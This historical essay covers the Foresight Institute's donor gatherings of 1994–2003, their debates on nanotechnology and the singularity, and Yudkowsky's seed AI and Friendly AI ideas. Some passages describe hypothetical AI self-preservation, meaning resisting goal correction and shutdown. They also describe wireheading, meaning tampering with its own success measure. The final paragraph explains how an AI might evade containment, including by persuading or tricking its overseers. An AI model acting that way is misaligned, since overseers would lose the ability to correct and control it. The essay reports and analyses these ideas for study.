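# The Foresight Institute's Senior Associates Gatherings and Vision Weekends

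## How the gatherings worked and who came

The Senior Associates Gatherings were weekend meetings that the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit, held for its regular donors from the mid-1990s on. By 2003 the institute was calling them Vision Weekends. Most of the talk was about nanotechnology, but around 2000 the meetings were also among the few places where people met in person to argue about machines smarter than humans.

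Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson and James C. Bennett founded the Foresight Institute in 1986. By its own account, the institute began together with Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* and adopted the book's theme that powerful technologies were coming and people needed strategies to secure the benefits and avoid harm from careless or malicious use.

The gatherings centred on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. Drexler expected such machines to be fast, and the software engineer Steven Vetter (1994) recorded the reasoning Drexler gave members in *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering*. A robot arm needs about a second to put together something the size of a bread box. Joining two parts half that size takes no longer, and the same is true of their parts, all the way down to small molecules. With about a hundred such stages,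 and all the arms at each stage working in parallel, almost any product would take roughly 100 seconds. Vetter admitted that this simplifies a great deal. Chemists have disputed the whole idea. The Foresight Institute (1993) reported with approval that Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, used the word "nanotechnology" in the same sense as its members. Ten years later Smalley argued in print that Drexler's molecular assemblers were physically impossible.

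Some of Foresight's members were also extropians, part of a 1990s transhumanist movement that favoured life extension, advanced technology and liberty and was organised largely by mailing list. When the institute announced its May 2000 meeting, Grigg (2000) forwarded the invitation to the extropians' list in *a coming gathering of Senior Associates at the Foresight Institute* and asked those who were going to report back. A speakers' list in the Extropy Institute's *Support our future* includes Peterson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey and the biotechnology writer Gregory Stock. Foresight put all five on its own programmes between 1997 and 2003.

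Both groups talked about a singularity, a predicted period of change so fast, usually because of smarter-than-human intelligence, that ordinary forecasting fails. The novelist Vernor Vinge had popularised the word. Drexler's version in 1994 did not depend on AI. According to Vetter, Drexler went through the history of life in powers of ten: billions of years of bacteria, hundreds of millions of years of mammals, and only about a hundred years of organised technology development. If the stages keep shrinking, the curve of change becomes almost vertical. Drexler then asked who in the room had children under five, and said those children would probably go through puberty and the singularity at the same time. That would have put the singularity before about 2010.

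### Members and the first meetings

A Senior Associate was a donor to Foresight or to one of its two sister organisations, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing and the Center for Constitutional Issues in Technology. In 1997 the pledge was at least $250 a year for five years, according to Peterson's *Archive of Announcements for May 2-4, 1997, Senior Associate Gathering* (1997). Most donors worked in technology or science, but the Foresight Institute's *vision weekend* (2005) also lists artists, ministers, pilots, full-time parents and a viscount. They came to do business as well as to talk. The Foresight Institute's photo captions from 1998 mention a member who had taken a job with a company after meeting its chief executive at an earlier gathering.

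It is unclear when the series began. In November 1992 Foresight held a general conference on nanotechnology in Palo Alto for over 200 people. It wrote in its February 1993 newsletter that it planned to repeat the conference in even-numbered years and hold technical research conferences in odd ones. The earliest Senior Associates meeting with a surviving account is the one Vetter described, held on 21 October 1994. The even-numbered year fits Foresight's plan, so the gatherings may have grown out of the general conference, though Vetter does not call this meeting the first. More than 70 members attended a single formal day of talks, with several days of looser discussion before and after.

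The Foresight Institute held at least one gathering every year from 1994 to 2003. At the 1995 gathering, two members, Marc Arnold and Jim Von Ehr, founded the Feynman Grand Prize, which offers $250,000 to whoever first builds both a nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale 8-bit adder, a simple computing device.

### Dates, places and prices

| Date | Place | Fee | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 1994 | Unknown | Unknown | Over 70 |
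| 1995 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 18–20 October 1996 | Holiday Inn, Palo Alto | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2–4 May 1997 | Holiday Inn, Palo Alto | $95 | Unknown |
| 29–31 May 1998 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 21–23 May 1999 | KnOwhere, Palo Alto | $215–265 | 200 announced |
| 19–21 May 2000 | Palo Alto, hotel unknown | $395–595 | 200 announced |
| 8–10 September 2000 | Crowne Plaza Cabaña, Palo Alto | $395–495 | 150 announced |
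| 20–22 April 2001 | Crowne Plaza Cabaña, Palo Alto | $395–595 | Unknown |
| 26–28 April 2002 | Crowne Plaza Cabaña, Palo Alto | Unknown | 200 announced |
| 2–4 May 2003 | Crowne Plaza Cabaña, Palo Alto | $395–595 | Unknown |

Foresight moved the gathering from autumn to spring in 1997, after members asked that it not coincide with Foresight's technical conference. Elaine Tschorn, Foresight's project manager, called that May's meeting an experimental "Mini-Gathering" and told members to expect a more informal and possibly smaller weekend than usual, since the last one had been only a few months before.

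Prices went up sharply after that. In 1999 registration cost $215, or $265 after 9 April, including all meals from Friday's reception to Sunday's lunch (Foresight Institute, 1999). *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (Foresight Institute, 2000) lists fees from $395 for early registration to $595 for late registration. By 2003 only full-time students could register for $395 (Foresight Institute, 2003). These fees did not cover the membership pledge or the hotel. Grigg complained to the extropians of missing "all the cool stuff by being poor and living in Alaska".

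There is no good evidence that any of these gatherings took place at Stanford University itself. The name of the hotel used in 1996 and 1997, the Holiday Inn Palo Alto/Stanford, may have misled people. The only direct claim is in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), which gives "Stanford University" as the location of the April 2001 gathering, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the Foresight Institute (2001) directed members to the Crowne Plaza Cabaña, and the timetable from the Foresight Institute (2001) lists the Bacchus and Portofino rooms, which members also used at the Cabaña the following year. Foresight did announce one early meeting at the university, the *First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology* (1989), but that was an invitational research conference. The exact venues for May 1998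 and May 2000 are unknown, though the 1998 venue was probably a hotel, because the timetable ends with members lounging by a pool.

### From short talks to workshops

The early weekends alternated talks with discussion. In 1997 each speaker had 15 or 30 minutes, and the audience usually had another 15 to respond. The weekends also included a good deal of play. According to the programme in the Foresight Institute's *1996 Senior Associate Gathering* (1996), members wrote on their badges the year in which they expected someone to win the Feynman Grand Prize, and revised the guess during the weekend. Teams competed at designing molecular objects on a computer. On the last afternoon each group took an invented headline from the future, such as the announcement of an Apollo-style nanotechnology project, and worked backwards to how it could have happened. The 1998 weekend added an open-mike evening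 where anyone who signed up could speak for ten minutes, according to the Foresight Institute's *Announcements for May 29-31, 1998, Senior Associate Gathering* (1998).

In 1999 Foresight dropped the lecture format. The "Group Genius" weekend described in the Foresight Institute's *1999 Foresight Gathering* (1999) took place at KnOwhere, a space built for group work, and followed the DesignShop, a workshop method from the consultancy MG Taylor. The meeting of May 2000 copied it on a larger scale, with at least a dozen tracks and more than a hundred group sessions on the schedule. The instructions to participants in the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) explain how it was meant to run:

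1. A group of 5 to 50 people received a question, a scenario or an exercise, with a suggested form for the answer. If they found it dull they could change direction, as long as they wrote down where they were going.
2. In the longer sessions, which Matt Taylor of MG Taylor led, each person first spent an hour answering at least three questions on flip charts. Subgroups then discussed the answers.
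3. A volunteer (the "Memetic Engineer") kept notes and carried them to a team called the Assembler, who typed up or copied the results.
4. The "Brain" read the results and decided which later sessions should have them.
5. A later group on a related subject began by criticising what the earlier group had produced. If they thought it sound they could build on it, or else start on something new.

The schedule left the equivalent of Sunday afternoon free for sessions that members proposed during the weekend. People could also bet on claims about the future in a market.

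The scheme relied on volunteers to write everything down and on a small team to digest it overnight or faster. Few of the results are public, so it is hard to tell how well this worked. Foresight went back to lectures that September, with 20 minutes for each talk, 10 for questions and 15 for informal conversation with the speaker. Two seminars ran beforehand, one of them with Vinge. Foresight limited each to ten members and asked for an $80 donation (Foresight Institute, 2000).

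The April 2001 gathering was a compromise between the two formats. A "provocateur" opened each of four tracks with a 20-minute argument, and workgroups of at most ten people then talked for 45 minutes. After a break, each track spent an hour merging its groups' conclusions, and "synthesists" reported to everyone. The timetable had three such rounds over the weekend.

Special interest groups run by members took up more and more of the evenings, and some met until eleven at night. The Foresight Institute's *Special Interest Group (SIG) Meetings* (2002) lists nine, including one on computer security, one on whether nanotechnology would give one side an unbeatable military or economic lead, and one that tried to diagram why outsiders were so hostile to discussing the technology at all.

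### How AI came onto the programme

In 1994 AI came up only in passing. Sceptics in the audience compared the promises of nanotechnology with the old, broken promises of AI research. Drexler answered that AI still had basic scientific questions open, such as what intelligence is, whereas nanotechnology needed only engineering. In the session on computer security, somebody suggested that if AIs ever reached human level, people could put many of them in a simulation to look for holes in a nanotechnology system before anyone built it. Vetter's summary of that discussion doesn't mention any worry that the AIs themselves might be dangerous.

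The 1996 programme had almost as little on AI. The closest it came was a question about whether control software, which was holding back robotics, would also hold back nanotechnology. Minsky's appearance in 1997 is not strong evidence of interest in AI, because he was a Foresight adviser who joined the programme late, and Peterson told members that nobody could know what he would talk about, though it would probably touch on nanotechnology. The 1998 programme included the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart and the science fiction writer David Brin, but had no session on AI.

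In May 2000, Foresight made "Confronting Singularity" the theme of the whole weekend. The announcement in *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000) still listed AI last of nine subjects, after nanoweapons, patent abuse and uploading (copying the structure of a particular brain into a computer so that the mind runs there). Foresight also rejected one part of the usual idea of a singularity, that forecasts beyond that point are useless. It wanted members to work out what they could know about the period and how to influence it by changing its starting conditions. Members could join a session on the risks of runaway AI.

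The Foresight Institute's *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (2000) lists nineteen talks for that September, four of them about AI or the singularity. The speakers for those four were Vinge, Minsky, the futurist John Smart and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then of the new Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The main event in 2002 was a debate between Stock and Kurzweil. The institute's *Senior Associates at Work and/or Play* (2002) advertised it as "BioFuture vs. MachineFuture". Stock expected parents to reshape human biology through their children's genes and people to wear their computers. Kurzweil expected computing inside the brain by 2030, and he expected this non-biological part to be far more powerful than the biological part by 2040. Three of that year's nine evening groups had "singularity" in their titles.

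Nanotechnology remained the main subject throughout these years. In 2003 only two of twelve talks were about AI. Ed Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, spoke on why AI research is so hard, and Yudkowsky gave the other talk.

### The change of name

Foresight adopted the name "Vision Weekend" between April 2002, when it still called the meeting a Senior Associates Gathering, and 18 April 2003, when KurzweilAI (2003) offered its readers a discount on the "Foresight Vision Weekend Annual Senior Associates Gathering". Both names appeared on the programme in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Vision Weekend* (2003) that May, and again a year later in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Vision Weekend* (2004). By 2005 Foresight called the donors "Participating Members" and the meeting simply the Vision Weekend. Its website now lists the older gatherings as Vision Weekends too, which makes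 the name look older than it is.

### Off the record

Foresight asked journalists not to report on the meetings. The rule was in force by 1997, and the Foresight Institute (2000) gave three reasons for it. Participants were supposed to try out controversial positions they might later abandon. Remarks on such subjects were easy to take out of context. Many members were also spokespeople for their organisations, so outsiders might mistake a private opinion for an official one. Reporters could still come if they joined as Senior Associates and paid like everyone else, and they could interview willing members separately.

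The rule had exceptions. Vetter published a long summary of the 1994 meeting, so the rule was either looser then or did not exist yet. In 2002 Foresight released some presentation files, which it said it had not done before, and linked to press coverage of the Kurzweil–Stock debate.

For most of the other weekends, the main evidence is the programme, which Foresight printed in advance with warnings that it might change. The 1997 programme was "tentative", and Foresight explained on it that the organisers redesigned these meetings in real time to suit whoever attended. The September 2000 programme was "subject to many changes at any time" and listed Minsky as "PROBABLE". Such programmes show whom Foresight had invited or hoped for and what the organisers thought members would want to discuss, but only someone who was there can confirm that a talk took place. Bostrom (2001) did so for his April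 2001 talk when he circulated the paper, *Existential Risks*, three weeks later and mentioned having presented it at the latest gathering.

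## The case for bringing the singularity sooner

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who was 20 at the time of the May 2000 gathering, wanted people to build a smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible. He thought nanotechnology might otherwise destroy humanity first.

### The race against nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) defined the singularity as the creation of an intelligence greater than human. His goal was for at least one such mind to have enough power to prevent a catastrophe, and he defined failure as any event that killed all intelligent life in the solar system. He considered AI the best way to succeed and nanotechnology the most likely cause of failure, mainly through its use in war. He worried less about self-replicating machines getting out of control by accident.

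Yudkowsky argued for hurrying by estimating when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010, and expected AI around 2020 and uploading around 2040. If nobody intervened, people would probably have nanotechnological weapons for about ten years before they had an AI that could protect them. He therefore set 2010 as the target for finishing the AI, and preferred 2005. He did not consider these the most likely dates, but he thought that missing them would probably mean losing the race.

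One of his planning rules was to assume that in any large group at least one person will do the thing you are worried about, which made it hard to rely on everyone holding back. Some people wanted the first superhuman mind to be an upload because a former human might be kinder than an AI. He wrote that even if they were right, sabotaging AI projects would make both kinds of singularity less likely and a nanotechnological war more likely.

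Yudkowsky compared plans by how much they changed the chances of each outcome. For example, suppose action A has a 30% chance of leading to war and a 50% chance of leading to a singularity, while action B has chances of 20% and 45%. If a singularity counts as +1 and a war as −1, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.25, so B is better even though it makes a singularity less likely. The method does not favour speed in itself. The case for speed rested on Yudkowsky's estimates, and the most important one was wrong, because nobody has built molecular nanotechnology as of late 2026.

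The plan also left the big decisions to the AI, which was to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". This plan is safe only if a very intelligent mind would also be a good one.

### How a seed AI would improve itself

Yudkowsky had in mind a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a person but would understand its own code and be able to rewrite it. He described the design in "Coding a Transhuman AI" 2.0a, which he hurried out on 18 May 2000, the day before the gathering opened. In *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the extropians' list that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived" and that he would take a copy to Foresight if he could print it.

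Some readers had objected that the idea was circular, because an AI whose goal is to get better at getting better has nothing definite to work on. Yudkowsky's answer is in a passage quoted by Dan Fabulich (2000), in *Re: SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*. The human brain has more than a hundred distinct areas, and each does a different job. If an AI has parts like these, it can improve one of them by the standard of that part's own job and never has to face the vague task of "making myself more intelligent". The process would go roughly like this:

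1. Programmers build the first version by hand and make it able to program.
2. The AI picks one of its parts and examines it as a separate piece of software.
3. It rewrites that part to do its job better.
4. The whole system is now slightly more capable, so it can find improvements it would have missed before, including in the parts it has already rewritten.

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to be naturally good at programming. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter, because people have no sense for perceiving code and must work out what it does line by line. A seed AI would have a "codic cortex" that did for code what the visual cortex does for sight. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) suggested that one way to build it was to run each line on about a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones to see how it behaves. The AI could then notice a missing safety check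 as directly as a person notices the edge of a knife. The codic cortex would only perceive code, while other parts of the AI would form ideas about it and decide what to change.

In the same discussion, Billy Brown (2000) explained how the gains could come in small steps. At first the AI would write code much as a human does. Its builders could then add, one at a time, a system for modelling software, a library of ready-made code generators, an exact memory of how its programming tools behave, and enough short-term memory to think about more than five to seven things at once. Brown expected the final version to write code several orders of magnitude faster than the first, and in a form no human could follow.

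Hal Finney, another member of the list, doubted that the codic cortex could do much more than existing compilers, which already make small local improvements to code, because larger improvements require understanding what the code is for. Fabulich replied that the rest of the AI would supply this understanding, but admitted that programmers would have to put much of it in by hand. He sometimes wondered whether Yudkowsky's claim was just that transhuman AI would be easy once somebody had hand-coded an AI.

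Matt Gingell (2000) objected to the hand-coding. Gingell wanted to connect a powerful learning system to raw data, such as the pixels of an image, and let it discover objects and cause and effect for itself. Self-improvement at the level of source code would then be "a historical footnote". Gingell's approach is much closer to how developers built the AI systems of 2026, which learned most of their abilities from data. Yudkowsky was right, though, that AI would be good at programming early on.

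The fourth step matters most for the speed of a singularity. Progress accelerates if each improvement makes the next one easier, but stalls if the easy improvements run out first. The modular design doesn't determine which will happen. In *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, Yudkowsky (2006) still defended the idea of strong self-improvement, but said he would now word it more cautiously, as a claim that it should be possible to build some strongly self-improving minds.

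### Reactions to the May 2000 gathering

Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur who shared Yudkowsky's aims, attended the gathering and was disappointed by the discussion. In *Re: Confronting The Singularity Conference*, Atkins (2000) called it great for meeting people and finding funding. But most participants seemed to him less well informed than the regulars on the extropians' list, and surprisingly conservative for people who were supposed to be looking forward to rapid change. He described their idea of the future as "star trekian" and found that very few of them wanted to speed up the singularity. He also found the group sessions noisy and chaotic, and got the impression that Foresight meant to stay focused on nanotechnology and not pursue other routes to a singularity. Minsky and Kurzweil did not attend.

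The sponsor was Technanogy, a company that supported young nanotechnology businesses. According to Atkins, its first project was a form of aluminium for more powerful rocket fuel. It hoped eventually to make spaceflight cheap, but was starting with Stinger missiles and other conventional weapons.

Eugene Leitl (2000), who had not attended, replied to Atkins that he had expected as much and that the fee of over $600 would have been better spent on books. He thought Foresight should live up to its name and move on to analysing risks and countermeasures, now that the mainstream had accepted nanotechnology. He also pointed out that nobody can be very "realistic" about a singularity, since forecasts are supposed to fail there.

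Atkins compared the members with an unusually radical group, so Atkins's report is weak evidence that they were conservative by ordinary standards. It is better evidence that Yudkowsky's programme had little support even at a meeting called "Confronting Singularity".

### The Singularity Institute

Two months later, Atkins, Yudkowsky and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the date as 27 July 2000. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, gives 22 July and leaves out Sabine Atkins.

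Neither source connects the founding with the gathering. According to the Wikipedia article, Brian Atkins and Yudkowsky met on the extropians' list, where both had been active for several years. Before the meeting, Yudkowsky had already proposed a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute in *The Plan to Singularity*. He guessed that it would take about $100,000 to start and was looking for someone else to run it. The two men may well have discussed it in Palo Alto, but there is no evidence that the weekend led to the founding.

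The new institute changed Yudkowsky's plan. He had wanted volunteers to develop the AI's basic architecture in the open, as they did with the Linux operating system, and businesses to build an industry on top of it. After July 2000, he thought a small private team might be enough. Brian and Sabine Atkins supported the institute with their own money until November 2002, when they announced that they could no longer afford to. *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (Yudkowsky, 2002) quotes their message.

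### From "sooner" to "swifter and safer"

In October 2000, Atkins told other extropians in *Re: JOIN THE EXI! FUND THE REVOLUTION!* (2000) that when Yudkowsky spoke of the singularity, "he means a friendly one". At the September gathering, with Minsky in the audience, Yudkowsky had given a talk on Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose goals stay benevolent as it improves itself. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) recalled Minsky's worry that an AI told to solve the Goldbach conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity in the process. Yudkowsky thought this showed that Minsky "hasn't gotten very far". He regarded the scenario as an elementary design error, in which a step towards a goal does damage that the goal was never meant to justify.

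Foresight's programmes had already included the session on runaway AI in May 2000 and one that Bostrom led on the dangers of the transition in April 2001. But the descriptions of the Singularity Institute's own evening sessions did not mention safety until 2002. In April 2001 Foresight listed an hour-long Singularity Institute session for "people who would like to make the Singularity happen sooner". A year later it advertised a half-hour session led by Yudkowsky on "Reaching for a Swifter and Safer Singularity". The description included the question of what members could do to affect the singularity directly, and the suggestion that small efforts could do tremendous good at such a critical moment. The advertised subject of his 2003 talk was a major risk from a sudden jump in computing power.

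Yudkowsky had argued in *The Plan to Singularity* that a fast enough computer might make up for a poorly designed mind by searching through far more possibilities. In 2000 he considered this a useful fallback if nanotechnology came first and made computers much faster. But faster computers would also help people who had no idea how to make an AI friendly. The talk as he gave it may have been broader. The Wikipedia article calls it "Foundations of Order" and says it argued that intelligence building on intelligence would be a new source of order, distinct from evolution, with humans as a transitional case.

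The best evidence of what Yudkowsky meant by "safer" is the Friendly AI draft he circulated on 18 April 2001, two days before that year's gathering. He had planned a short addition to "Coding a Transhuman AI", but eight months later he told the list that it was more than twice as long as the rest of the work (Yudkowsky, 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*). He published the first full version in June 2001 as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001).

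Yudkowsky argued that an AI would not turn selfish or rebel just because humans do. Evolution gave humans those tendencies, and an AI would have no complex tendencies except the ones its programmers gave it. This does not make an AI safe, because an AI with almost any goal has some reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The draft discussed these "convergent subgoals", as well as "wireheading", in which an AI tampers with its own measure of success instead of doing its job.

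Much of the design dealt with mistakes by the programmers. If they give an AI the wrong goal and later try to change it, an AI that simply wants to achieve that goal will resist, because the change would make success less likely. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat the programmers' statements as evidence about what they were trying to describe, so that a correction would be useful information and the AI would have no reason to resist it. The AI would also study what had led the programmers to their moral views, so that it could correct their errors and eventually depend less on the programmers. The difficulty is making the AI care about the right thing behind the evidence. Nobody has built an AI on this design, so its effectiveness is unknown.

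Making the singularity safer did not mean slowing it down. The draft's table of contents marks only one possible policy, "selective support", with a plus sign. It marks regulation and "relinquishment", the proposal to give up developing dangerous technologies, with a minus.

Yudkowsky later rejected part of the thinking behind his early plans. According to Timelines, he realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Developing AI before nanotechnology was no longer enough, because an AI with the wrong goals could be as deadly as the war it was supposed to prevent. The institute also dropped Flare, a programming language it had started in July 2001 to help build a seed AI. According to the Wikipedia article, the institute's staff had decided they did not understand the theory well enough for a new language to help.

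### Forecasts of acceleration

John Smart and Ray Kurzweil also ran singularity sessions at the gatherings, but they mostly wanted to explain and predict the acceleration of technology. Smart's 2002 session covered why change seemed to be speeding up both in the universe and on Earth, and whether nanotechnology would continue the rapid improvement of computer chips. That year Kurzweil gave a talk on the case for exponential progress and led a late-night discussion of how fast the singularity was approaching. Amara Angelica (2002), in *Singularity is a major focus of Foresight SIGs*, also listed a session on long-term bets, including Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation.

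If technology accelerates by a general law, there is much less reason to devote your life to making the singularity happen sooner. Yudkowsky said he was describing how to change the future, not predicting it. Kurzweil's forecasts could still provoke strong reactions. After he spoke at Foresight's technical conference in 2000, a graduate student called the idea of merging with machines "the most hideous message that has been proposed in human history". Many in the audience giggled, according to a news story quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*.

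The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to measure whether a singularity was happening. He suggested that if the world economy began to double every 5 years instead of every 15, something fundamental would have changed. He turned this into a claim that members could bet on.

### The idea futures market

Foresight set up a market in such claims at the 1999 gathering. Members traded coupons that paid 100 if a claim turned out true and nothing otherwise. The Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists the highest price anyone had offered for each claim's coupon and the lowest price anyone would accept.

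In 2000, members could buy a coupon on the claim that someone would create an upload before 2030 for 60, or sell one for 20. A member who thought the chance was 80% could expect to gain 20 on average by buying, and one who thought it was 10% could expect to gain 10 by selling. Members who put the chance between 20% and 60% had no reason to take either offer, but they could post a new one and narrow the range. So the group's odds were 20–60%, which is a very vague estimate compared with a narrow range such as 52–55%.

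| Claim | Odds in 2000 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The first intelligence in a computer will be an upload | 52–55% | Almost certainly false |
| Someone will create an upload before 2030 | 20–60% | Undecided, but nobody has uploaded a person |
| World output will double in 2025–30 | 25–50% | Undecided, but very unlikely |
| Someone will win the Feynman Grand Prize by 2010 | 25–30% | False |
| Someone will win it by 2015 | 40–50% | False |
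| Someone will win it by 2020 | 65–75% | False |

Members added the two claims about uploading after a discussion on the Friday evening of the May 2000 gathering. The traders thought it slightly more likely than not that an upload would come before any other computer intelligence, but Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive about twenty years before uploading. He was right about the order. The meaning of "intelligence" is debatable, but AI systems that hold conversations and write software satisfy most ordinary meanings of the word.

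World output would have to grow by almost 15% a year to double in five years. It has recently been growing by about 3% a year. If it grows at that rate in 2026 too, it would have to grow by about 18% in each of the remaining four years.

Hanson's claim might not detect the kind of singularity Yudkowsky had in mind. The two argued at length in 2008 about how fast an AI could improve itself, in blog posts collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In a later discussion, Yudkowsky said he expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year, rather than climb through ever higher rates, until an AI suddenly killed everyone. In that case, the market would show nothing unusual beforehand, and nobody would be alive to collect on the bet.

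The market was also very small. Members added only $1,300 in 2000, and Foresight put the money into a stock market fund. One participant was so confident about the Feynman Grand Prize that they bought every coupon on offer for less than 90. Others quickly bid the prices back down, but if one enthusiast can buy that large a share of the coupons in a weekend, the prices are weak evidence of what the community believes. In 2002 Ken Kittlitz, who helped run the market, led a session on creating a larger real-money market, with higher limits and more people allowed to trade.

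## The case that the transition is the danger

Some members worried more about what would happen to people in the singularity than about when it would come. A mind much smarter than humans might not share their aims, and people might get only one chance to build it properly.

### The sessions planned for May 2000

Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, was due to run a session on "run-away AI" at the May 2000 gathering. According to the Foresight Institute's topics list, members had to assume that human-level AI was possible and would probably arrive within 5 to 30 years, by design or by accident. It would be better than people at redesigning itself and could replace its own main goal. It would be hard to contain, because it could act directly or talk somebody into helping it. Voss thought the best anyone could do was to use philosophy and psychology to predict its goals. That meant asking what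 values a rational mind would arrive at, how its surroundings would shape its opinion of humans, and whether the motives its builders gave it would still steer it later on.

The next year, Yudkowsky's Friendly AI draft dealt with almost the opposite problem, that an AI would resist any change to its goal. If he was right, an AI is unlikely to replace its main goal on purpose, though it might still damage the goal by accident while rewriting its code.

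Some members hoped to keep up with AI by uploading themselves. But according to the notes for the uploading session, which Voss was also helping to run, AI would probably be much easier to achieve than uploading, and people who enhanced their brains with AI would soon fall behind AIs that had no human brain to work around. People would then depend on the AIs being harmless or obedient.

Josh Hall, a computer scientist who worked on nanotechnology, planned a session on why fixed laws for robots would fail. The novelist Isaac Asimov invented three such laws, which put human welfare ahead of the robots' own, but his later robots learned to reinterpret them. Companies hire the cleverest people they can find to get around tax laws, and Hall thought it silly to expect a hyperintelligent AI to act differently. He wanted to give machines a sense of right and wrong, so that they would want to behave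 well.

In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) compared moral codes with grammars. On his account, people are born ready to learn a moral code, and a code tends to survive if it helps a society prosper, even when following it goes against a person's interests. Hall hoped for an ethics as valuable to machines as to people, since the machines would probably build smarter ones. But he also held that moral codes spread because people in a group benefit from cooperating. A machine far more capable than humans may gain very little from cooperating with them, so it is unclear why it would keep a code that protects them.

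Bostrom's session was about how quickly AI might advance. The notes gave two estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain, 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. Nanotechnology was expected to provide far more than either, and to allow much better brain scans, which programmers could use to copy the brain's methods. Members were then to discuss whether an AI that improved itself would quickly become superintelligent or run into diminishing returns. If the process was fast, people might not have time to notice a bad design and fix it, as they might in a slow one.

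### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Two months before the gathering, Bill Joy had made these dangers national news. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so people could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. Markoff (2000) reported that in a 20,000-word essay for the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, Joy asked scientists and engineers to step back from advances that might threaten the human species.

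Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might be able to copy themselves and spread, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also expected these technologies to need little more than knowledge, while nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. In an interview with Casey Walker, he said that a nation, a company, a group or an individual could cause a disaster, even with good intentions.

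He proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should give up developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the search for the knowledge behind them. He pointed out that the United States had already given up biological weapons. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004), the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama later joined him in calling for a moratorium.

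The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, a Foresight adviser, replied that a ban would have to work perfectly. In the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*, he argued that if 99.99% of developers obeyed, the remaining 0.01%, the least responsible people in the field, would have the technology to themselves. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the extropian philosopher Max More called relinquishment ethically appalling as well as unworkable.

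Merkle's argument is strong if one violation is enough to cause a catastrophe. It is weaker if a ban would delay the violation, because people could use the extra years to prepare defences. But a ban on all the relevant research would also stop most of the work on defences.

Foresight planned to address the dispute at its May 2000 meeting, in a long session comparing encouraging new technology with relinquishing some of it. The Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists Joy among the people in its photographs. The organisers had also tentatively scheduled him for a discussion of whether anyone debugging a human-level AI should have to take a Hippocratic oath.

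### The Foresight Guidelines

Foresight thought people could influence how the singularity turned out, and its most concrete attempt was a set of safety guidelines for nanotechnology. Drexler, Merkle, Peterson and at least nine others had drafted them at a workshop in Monterey in February 1999, and were still debating whether they were ready for wide publication when Joy's essay came out. Joy joined a session on the draft at the May gathering and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Foresight released the first public version on 14 June, according to its *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

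The version with Joy's suggestion, from the Foresight Institute, has these main demands:

- Artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Designers could make them depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature.
- A device that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it, so that any copying error scrambles the whole plan. This would keep the machines from evolving.
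- Devices could also depend on instructions that somebody broadcasts from outside, or stop working after a set date.
- Replicating systems should leave an audit trail.
- Developers should share their manufacturing tools only with people who accept the guidelines. Those who comply could get cheaper insurance, and those who misuse the technology should face liability or prosecution.

Foresight wanted the industry to adopt these rules voluntarily, as biologists had done with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and hoped the rules would eventually become specific enough to enforce by law. It did not endorse a treaty, partly because, as Merkle argued, a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to those who ignored it.

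The rules deal best with accidents. A responsible company could follow all of them and make a runaway replicator very unlikely, but a terrorist would leave out the safeguards. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, admitted that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines, and wanted an "immune system" to detect and disable hostile devices. He also wrote that open discussion of long-term risks and regulation had made it hard to get the guidelines accepted.

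The guidelines of 2000 do not mention AI, and their technical safeguards would do little to control one. An AI needs only electricity and computers, so there is no rare "vitamin" to withhold. A seed AI is supposed to rewrite itself, so encrypting its code against changes would defeat its purpose. An expiry date would give an AI with almost any goal a reason to remove it. Making an AI depend on outside instructions comes closest to a real safeguard, but an AI much smarter than the person sending them might persuade or trick that person.

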